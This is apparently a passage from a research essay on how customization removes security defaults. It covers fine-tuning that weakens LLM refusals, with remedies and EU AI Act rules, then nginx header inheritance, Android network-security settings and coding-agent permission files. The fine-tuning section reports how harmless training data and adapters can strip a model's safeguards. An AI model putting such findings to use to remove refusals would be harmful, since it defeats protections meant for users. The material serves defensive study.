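**Screening the data** removes harmful examples before training. OpenAI was already doing this in 2023. Screening requires the vendor to inspect customers' data, which may be private or commercially sensitive, and it works only as well as the screening tool. It also can't prevent the losses described above, because the examples that cause them are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safeguards and that such examples can pass toxicity checks.

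Screening is more useful where ordinary data contain bad advice. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) scores doctors' replies in a public medical dataset against five categories of risk to patients, then has a model rewrite the unsafe ones. The rewritten replies stay in the training set, so a wrong correction could teach the fine-tuned model a new error.

**Mixing in safety examples** keeps some refusals in the training objective, as the λ term does. In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca with safety examples added. Adding 250 examples reduced the rate of harmful replies from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples, the rate was 22.1%, still four times the original model's 5.5%.

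Lyu and colleagues had more success on direct requests. Adding 2,483 safety examples to the maths data cut Llama 2's compliance with them from 11.0% to 0.25% without a safety prompt. But the examples protected mainly against requests that resembled them. When the harmful request came at the end of what looked like a maths problem, the tuned model still complied in 14% of cases, compared with 4% for the original model.

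**Restricting the training** limits how far the weights can move. In 2023, OpenAI let customers choose only the number of passes through the data. A vendor could also impose an objective like the one that protects the opening tokens, which lowered Llama 2's task scores by between 0.6 and 4.3 points. The customer gets a somewhat less specialised model and can't check what the vendor has held fixed.

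**Testing the tuned model** can stop a weakened model from reaching users, though testing alone doesn't preserve the safeguards. The operator has to test specifically for safety loss. In *SPQR* (2025), a study of image generators, picture quality and faithfulness to the prompt often held steady or improved after fine-tuning while harmful output returned, so an operator who tested only those two qualities would have approved the model.

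A single safety test isn't conclusive either. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with different random seeds, and the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Cao and colleagues saw differences of up to 26 points between seeds. An operator should therefore test the exact version it deploys, and test again after retraining, even if the data hasn't changed.

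If a fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests, the operator may be able to repair it without retraining. Chhabra and colleagues took the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal in the original model and strengthened it in the tuned model's weights. In the financial version of Gemma 2, compliance with harmful financial requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0%, while refusals of harmless requests rose by 1.3 percentage points and accuracy on a general reading test dropped from 91% to 86%. In the financial version of Llama 2, the repair hardly changed compliance (8.5% to 7.0%).

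### Adapters as a partial return to extending

An adapter stores the changes from fine-tuning separately from the vendor's weights. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA leaves W alone and trains two much smaller tables, A and B. The model then computes with

W′ = W + BA.

Adding BA to W resembles extending a list with E = D ∪ U, except that a new list entry can't cancel an old one. Because BA and W are summed as numbers, BA can offset whatever in W produced a refusal. While the adapter is attached, the safeguards are as exposed as in other fine-tuning. The runs in the table of five datasets, including those in which all 21 versions lost refusals, used LoRA.

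Fine-tuning with adapters may weaken safeguards somewhat less than retraining all of a model's weights. When trained on general or programming instructions, LoRA versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests, compared with 53% to 84% for fully retrained versions. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods used different training settings.

An adapter leaves the original model intact, so an operator who finds a problem can detach it and recover the vendor's model with every trained safeguard. An application can also attach the adapter only for the work that needs it. For example, a hospital could use one for discharge summaries and send staff's general questions to the unmodified model. Neither option is possible if the operator merges BA into W and keeps only the result.

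Some methods try to make the adapter safer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one that compares an adapter's changes with a version restricted to safety-associated directions in the weights, and uses that version instead if the two differ too much. Others constrain each training step.

Like a copied rule list, an adapter doesn't include the vendor's later improvements. It fits the weights the operator trained it on, so when the vendor releases a safer model, the operator generally has to train and test a new adapter.

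### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

Fine-tuning can also change who is legally responsible for a model. The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, and European Commission guidelines from 2025 set out when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the main test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold is that the modification uses one third of the computing power used to train the original.

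The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning falls below that threshold and that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A modifier who becomes a provider has obligations only for the modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The threshold doesn't apply to the original vendor, whose own fine-tuning counts as part of the same model's life cycle. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that the threshold can be hard to apply because a modifier may not know how much computing power the vendor used.

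The computing power used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to how much of its safeguards are lost. Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, in runs of about half an hour each on a single processor. Fine-tuning on general or programming instructions raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 0.7% to between 11% and 22%. Such a run uses far less than a third of the computing power of the original training, so the operator would ordinarily not become the model's provider under these guidelines, unless a regulator judged that the loss of refusals had significantly changed the model's systemic risk.

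## What research on security settings shows about lost defaults

People were losing security defaults to customization long before they configured AI models, and some of the older cases are much better documented. Two of them help distinguish accidental losses from deliberate ones. In the web server nginx, adding one setting can silently remove others, so operators lose protections they meant to keep. In Android apps, a setting that developers leave out keeps its default value, so when a protection is lost, somebody has usually written a line to switch it off.

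### One added header in nginx

A web server sends the browser short instructions, called response headers, with every page. Several protect the visitor. Strict-Transport-Security, or HSTS, makes the browser use only encrypted connections to the site. X-Frame-Options can stop other sites from displaying the page inside their own, which attackers do to get people to click on things they can't see. Content-Security-Policy limits where a page's scripts may come from.

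An nginx configuration consists of nested blocks. An operator can set headers for a whole site in a "server" block and for one part of it in a "location" block inside:

```nginx
server {
    add_header Strict-Transport-Security "max-age=31536000" always;
    add_header X-Frame-Options "DENY" always;

    location /reports/ {
        add_header Cache-Control "no-store" always;
    }
}
```

The server sends the home page with both security headers, but it sends pages under /reports/ with only Cache-Control, which keeps browsers from storing copies of them. A block inherits the outer headers only if it has none of its own, so when the operator added Cache-Control for the reports, those pages lost both security headers. The site looks the same afterwards, and anyone who checks the home page will find both headers in place.

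Users were asking about this kind of behaviour by January 2011. In *proxy_set_header at http level*, the nginx developer Dounin (2011) confirmed that a related command worked in the same all-or-nothing way, and replied "No" when the user asked whether that could change. A year later, somebody asked whether the behaviour of add_header was a bug. Dounin (2012) answered in *Is this a bug???* that it was intended and applied to every command that builds up a list. *Clarified add_header inheritance* (Dounin, 2014) added a paragraph on the rule to the manual's entry for add_header only in February 2014.

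In *Add inherited keyword for altering directive inheritance*, Haravikk formally requested a way to inherit headers. Haravikk wanted X-Frame-Options on every site on a server, but most of the sites already had a header of their own, so the shared one had no effect there. Dounin closed the request. He preferred special commands for particular headers and feared that a general mechanism would grow into an "inheritance editor".

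Two years later, a user called aeris commented on the same request. An upgrade to a vendor's configuration file had added one header to the main location block, and the site's HSTS, Content-Security-Policy and other security headers disappeared. The vendor's added line had replaced the operator's protections, even though the operator hadn't customized anything at that point.

Experienced administrators made the same mistake. End Point Dev's *nginx add_header surprises testing* (2020) describes headers that appeared on only some responses, and notes that other web servers typically add headers together. F5's *Avoiding the Top 10 NGINX Configuration Mistakes* (2022) lists forgetting how inheritance works fourth. F5, which owns nginx, writes that it sometimes sees the mistakes on its list in configurations by its own nginx engineers.

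Arch Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, had to repair its own websites in August 2024 because the HSTS header was missing from some addresses (Klausen, 2024, *Fix missing HSTS header for some URLs due to nginx "directive inheritance"*). Klausen moved the header into a separate file and inserted a reference to that file before every group of add_header lines. The fix changed 15 files. Unlike a copy, the reference picks up later changes to the shared file, but whoever next writes a block with its own header has to remember to include the reference.

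None of these accounts measures how often sites lose headers this way, but they show that even people who know the software well can miss the loss.

### Why the trap is still the default

A remedy arrived with nginx 1.29.3, which CodeIT's *nginx 1.29.3 mainline with brotli* (2025) packaged that October. It has a new command, add_header_inherit. Arutyunyan, in *Headers filter*, the change that introduced it, defines three values:

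| Value | What happens to the outer block's headers |
|---|---|
| on (the default) | The inner block inherits them only if it has none of its own |
| merge | nginx adds them to the inner block's headers |
| off | The inner block doesn't inherit them |

With "merge", the reports page in the example would have all three headers. The operator can write the line once at the top of the configuration, because inner blocks inherit it. Without that line, nginx behaves as it did in 2011, although NGINX acknowledges in its release announcement that headers could "silently disappear" under the old rule.

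The values are also easy to confuse, since "on" sounds like it turns inheritance on. skills.sh's *nginx knowledge patch*, a file meant to teach AI agents about recent nginx features, gives "add_header_inherit on" as the fix, with an incorrect comment that the outer headers are now kept. An agent that followed this advice would write a configuration that drops them.

Compatibility is one reason to leave the default alone. Suppose a site has a strict Content-Security-Policy for all pages and a looser one for its administration pages, which need extra scripts. Under the old rule, the administration pages get only the looser policy. If an upgrade switched every site to merging, those pages would get both. As Haravikk pointed out, a second policy can only add restrictions, so the browser would block the extra scripts and the pages could stop working.

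The old rule also has the advantage of simplicity. Carter (2023), in *Added merge inheritance to proxy_set_header*, proposed inheritance for the related command, and the nginx developer Roman Arutyunyan replied that the existing rules were at least simple, because a single block shows the full list of headers. Under merging, a reader has to gather the list from several levels. He suggested an explicit instruction to inherit instead. Carter agreed and revised the patch, promising that existing configurations would not be affected.

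nginx's developers don't always put compatibility first. The next release, 1.29.4, began to reject a nonstandard line ending that earlier versions had accepted in some requests, because attackers could exploit differences in how servers read it. NGINX called this a deliberate shift from compatibility to security and warned that some older clients would get errors. It also expected the vast majority of users not to notice, and it probably couldn't have said the same about headers, since a new default could alter responses on any site that sets them at two levels.

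Anthropic made a similar compromise when it added the "$defaults" marker to Claude Code. Existing users get predictable behaviour, but operators who never hear of the new option remain exposed. Google took a middle course with Android. It ties each stricter default to the Android version that an app's developers say they are targeting, so an old app keeps the old default until its developers target a newer version.

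### Android's settings file

When an app connects to a server over HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, it checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server. Android does this correctly by default. For years, developers who needed something different, such as a connection to a test server, had to replace the check with their own code.

*Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2012 study in which Fahl and colleagues examined 13,500 popular free apps and found that faulty checks left 8% open to interception. Among the apps with custom checking code, 95% had code that turned the check off. Georgiev and colleagues traced similar faults that year to confusing programming interfaces and a lack of safe defaults.

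In 2016, Google introduced a settings file that lets developers declare exceptions without writing any checking code. This file allows unencrypted HTTP for one domain:

```xml
<network-security-config>
  <domain-config cleartextTrafficPermitted="true">
    <domain>media.example.com</domain>
  </domain-config>
</network-security-config>
```

It doesn't affect other domains or which certificates the app trusts. According to *Towards HTTPS Everywhere on Android* (Possemato and Fratantonio, 2020), when the file omits a setting, Android takes it from a broader section of the file or, if there is none, from its own defaults. The file merges with the defaults by key, so the nginx accident can't happen here.

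The defaults became stricter over time:

| Android version the app targets | Unencrypted HTTP | Certificates installed by the phone's user |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or earlier | Allowed | Trusted |
| 7 to 8.1 | Allowed | Not trusted |
| 9 or later | Blocked | Not trusted |

Someone with access to a phone, such as an abusive partner, can install a certificate and then read the traffic of any app that trusts user-installed certificates. Google's app store began requiring new apps to target Android 9 or later in August 2019 and extended the requirement to updates that November.

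### How many developers lowered the defaults

Oltrogge and colleagues collected 1,335,322 free apps from the store, all updated since August 2016. Of these, 99,212 had a custom settings file. The researchers compared the files with Android's defaults and found that 88,174 of them, or 88.87%, made the app less secure. That percentage is slightly too low because the total includes 2,812 obfuscated apps that the researchers did not analyse. Among the 96,400 they did analyse, the share was 91%.

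| What the file does | Apps |
|---|---|
| Allows HTTP, in an app that targets Android 9 or later | 84,060 |
| – for all domains | 57,123 |
| – for named domains | 34,246 |
| Trusts certificates installed by the user | 8,606 |
| Accepts only particular certificates for a domain ("pinning") | 663 |

Some apps appear in more than one row. Only pinning adds protection.

When a default is already strict, the main reason to write a settings file is to loosen it, so the figure of 88.87% doesn't mean that customizing is harmful nine times out of ten. The number of apps with a file rose steeply around the time Android 9 began to block HTTP, which suggests that many developers wrote one to get HTTP back.

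The figure also doesn't describe apps in general, since 93% of them had no such file. But many of those had an older on/off switch for HTTP, which Android applies only if the file is absent. Oltrogge and colleagues counted 174,369 apps targeting Android 9 or later that used the switch to allow HTTP everywhere. Together with the 84,060 that used the file, they make up 42% to 46% of the 565,910 apps subject to the strict default, depending on how many had both. The default therefore held in a little over half of these apps.

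An app that allows HTTP may never use it, so the researchers intercepted the traffic of 40 apps that allowed it. Of 20 chosen at random, 13 sent user data without encryption, including a school app that sent usernames and passwords. Of the other 20, which were likely to handle sensitive data, 11 used HTTP, and all 11 sent login details such as email addresses or passwords.

Possemato and Fratantonio found a similar result in a different sample, 125,419 of the most installed apps in summer 2019. Only 16,332 set any network policy, whether through the file or the switch, and 84.8% of those allowed HTTP.

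A poor default can persist after it is changed, because the change does little for products that stay on the old version. In a follow-up in spring 2020, the researchers downloaded 108,542 of the same apps again and found that 67% still allowed HTTP. In 58% of those, or 42,353 apps, nobody had chosen to allow it. The apps targeted an older version of Android, so its looser default applied.

### Choices that somebody else had made

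A developer can explicitly allow HTTP without having thought about it. Oltrogge and colleagues found the same passage from the documentation of MoPub, an advertising service, in 1,609 apps. It allows HTTP everywhere except on example.com, a placeholder domain. The developers had pasted it in unchanged, so the only domain they protected was one their apps had no reason to contact.

Advertising services were a major reason for such choices. Possemato and Fratantonio studied the 29 most widely used advertising libraries, which are ready-made components that show ads in an app. Eleven required developers to allow HTTP throughout the app, and none explained the consequences. One of them, Du Apps, needed this exemption because Android 9 had begun to block HTTP, but its documentation described the change as "required for target SDK28", which is Android 9.

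MoPub made the request because its library shows whichever ad wins an automatic auction, and the winning advertiser's server may not support HTTPS. Android's file permits exceptions for named domains, but nobody can name the winners in advance, so the developer has to allow unencrypted connections throughout the app. In practice the exemption was almost unnecessary. When Possemato and Fratantonio monitored a popular game that used MoPub, the library contacted 83 domains and used HTTPS for all but one, a MoPub server that hosted an image.

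The researchers then built an extension to Android's file that allows an exception for a single component, so the ad library could use HTTP while the app's logins and messages stayed under the default. GitHub's named prompt sections serve the same purpose in the Copilot SDK. If operators can't change only what they need to, they will loosen more than they want to, even if they fully understand the rules.

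Ad libraries explain only part of the pattern, though. In the 2019 sample, 89% of apps with one of these libraries allowed HTTP, but so did 84% of those without one. The search tool probably missed some libraries, so the true gap may be different.

Some developers allowed unencrypted connections unnecessarily. Where a file allowed HTTP for named domains, Oltrogge and colleagues checked whether the servers also supported HTTPS. They found working HTTPS connections for 8,935 apps, about a quarter of those that named domains. The researchers conclude that lowering the default was "usually unnecessary". That goes further than this figure supports, but thousands of developers could apparently have kept the default without any drawback. Many of the servers redirected visitors from HTTP to HTTPS, and the researchers suspect that developers relied on these redirects. An attacker can still intercept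 the first, unencrypted request before the redirect.

Developers also loosened settings for testing. Android's file has a separate section for exceptions that apply only to test versions of an app, and 9,904 apps used it to trust user-installed certificates. But 8,606 apps trusted them in the released version, a weakness that Google's Gmail app also had in 2019.

### What inheriting defaults doesn't prevent

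Android's merging rule lets developers loosen protections deliberately, but it also lets them add protections that never take effect. In 1,310 apps, the settings file had a full web address where only a domain name belongs. Such an app builds without an error, and Android ignores the setting. In Possemato and Fratantonio's first sample, 102 apps pinned certificates, but nine had another line in the same file that cancelled the pinning. The researchers believe these nine were mistakes, since a developer who didn't want pinning probably wouldn't have listed the certificates.

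A correct setting can also fail because other software doesn't apply it. Android relies on networking libraries to block HTTP, and three of the ten that Possemato and Fratantonio tested didn't. Rules in an AI product can fail the same way when they depend on a separate component to apply them.

Developers can also still replace Android's certificate check with their own code, which in some cases takes precedence over the settings file. Oltrogge and colleagues ran an automatic tool on 15,000 apps and found vulnerable certificate-checking code in 5,511, or 36.7%. Many apps therefore still contained dangerous custom code after a safer way to customize became available. The rise from 8% in 2012 doesn't show that apps got worse, because the two studies used different tools and the newer one couldn't tell whether an app ever ran the code.

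### Permissions in coding agents' settings

Developers now publish settings for AI agents much as they publish code. In September 2026, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,171 public repositories (project folders on GitHub) for *Scanning the Harness*. They found 2,660 complete setups with at least two kinds of component and 511 collections of skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts. The table covers the three security findings from the complete setups.

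| Finding | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with the relevant component |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside tool without a fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Broad permission to run commands | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Broad advance approval of tools in a skill | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| At least one of these | 409 | 15.4% | – |

If a setup doesn't lock a tool to a specific version, the agent may run new code from the tool's publisher even if nobody has edited the settings. Automatic updates are welcome for a vendor's safety rules but risky for an outside publisher's tools, because the update could contain anything.

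These rates are much lower than those in the Android studies, but they measure something different. Kapner and colleagues counted settings that warrant review, without comparing each setup to a safe default or checking whether the person who wrote it had a good reason for those settings. They searched in places that favour well-advertised projects, so the figures don't represent all agent users. Anthropic found broad shell permissions far more often among its own users, perhaps because people keep such rules in unpublished personal files.

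One finding concerns "allowed-tools", an optional field in a skill. An author might reasonably list one tool there to confine the skill to it. In Claude Code, however, the field approves the listed tools in advance and leaves all the others available under the usual rules. If the author lists Python, the agent can run Python programs without asking until the user sends the next message. Rules that block a tool or require confirmation still apply. The study doesn't show how many of the 101 authors misread the name, but anyone who did would have given the agent more freedom when they meant to restrict it.

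Claude Code's "dontAsk" permission mode refuses any action that would need approval, but its name could lead people to think the agent will go ahead without asking.

Kapner and colleagues misread a rule themselves. Many setups allow every use of "find", a command that searches for files. Because find has an option that runs other programs, the scanner classed this permission as allowing any program to run. But Claude Code doesn't automatically approve that option, or the one that deletes files, even when a setup allows find. The researchers withdrew 62 findings after discovering this exception in Anthropic's documentation.

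To guard against such errors, the team had written a separate program to check the scanner's results. Both programs relied on the same assumption, so they gave the same result for `find`. The team members study agent permissions professionally, yet they had judged the rule by what the command can do, and most operators would probably do the same.

### How well the remedies work

The evidence on remedies is mostly observational. The Android researchers studied settings that developers had already chosen, and Kapner and colleagues state that nobody has tested their recommendations experimentally. In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign operators to different versions of the settings screen, have them add one rule to an agent's block list, and count the defaults still in force afterwards. They should also ask operators which defaults they think are still in force, to distinguish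 accidental removals, which a clearer screen could prevent, from deliberate ones.

Requiring an explicit instruction to remove a default should prevent accidents like the one in nginx, but Android shows the limits of this remedy. Developers there had to write a line to allow HTTP again, and more than 40% of the apps under the strict default had one. The breadth of the available exceptions also matters. Among apps that used the file to allow HTTP, more allowed it for every domain than for particular ones, though naming domains takes only a few more lines. A product could accept exceptions only for named targets, but operators would need to be able to name them, and developers with advertising libraries could not.

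Warning operators that an edit will remove a protection would help those who don't realize it. Oltrogge and colleagues blame much of the problem on documentation that doesn't make the risks clear and on weak support in Android's programming tools. Possemato and Fratantonio note that developers get no warning when one line cancels another. Neither study measured what a warning would change. Warnings can also become less effective with repetition. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands after seeing 50 prompts. A warning that appears only when an edit removes a protection would be much rarer, so people might take more notice of it.

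Printing the effective configuration spares operators from having to find out by trial and error which settings apply. The nginx user aeris had to request pages at random to see which headers came back, a method that can miss a fault like the one at Arch Linux, which affected only some addresses. But even an expert can misread a complete and accurate list of rules, as the find example shows. It is safer to also run a few tests, such as asking the agent to do something that a default should block, in an environment where it can't damage anything.

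Linters, programs that scan configuration files for likely mistakes, can catch an accident before it reaches users. Gixy's *Redefining Response Headers by add_header Directive* describes a check for the nginx trap. It compares the headers in each inner block with those outside and reports any that nginx will drop. It rates the loss of a security header as medium severity and the loss of most others as low. The rating also depends on the header's value, so losing "Cache-Control: no-store", which protects private pages, is rated more serious than losing a setting that only makes a site faster.

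But passing a linter's check doesn't show that a developer understood the setting. Android's linter warns developers who pin one certificate without listing a spare. Of the 663 apps with pinning, 566 listed a spare, but in 47 of those the spare was useless. Some developers had entered a row of As or changed a single character of the first entry, which was enough to stop the warning.

Linters also raise false alarms, which teach people to ignore their warnings. Kapner and colleagues started with 31 checks, which flagged 25.5% of setups. After they kept only the six that held up best on review, corrected the find error, and excluded harmless cases, the share fell to 17.9%. Many of the discarded alerts concerned differences between instruction files for different agents, which may well have been intentional. A check for missing vendor defaults would likewise flag operators who replaced a list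 on purpose. It would also have to track product versions, since a rule's meaning can change between releases.

The strongest remedy is to refuse to publish unsafe configurations, but it depends on how well they are inspected. Google announced in 2016 and 2017 that its store would block apps with unsafe certificate checks. Oltrogge and colleagues submitted test apps with 18 variants of such code, and the store accepted 16, including apps that did not check certificates at all. It blocked one that ignored every connection error in a built-in browser window, but accepted the same code behind a switch meant for debugging. The researchers point out that existing tools could have detected the vulnerable code in their tests, so the failure was in Google's inspection, not in the idea of blocking.

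Simpler release rules were easier to enforce. The store doesn't accept apps built in test mode, and Android ignores the file's test section in released apps, so exceptions that developers put there never reach users. The store can also read the targeted Android version from the app without judging the quality of any code. An AI vendor could apply similar rules, for instance by letting operators loosen a default in a test environment and ending the exception when they release the product.
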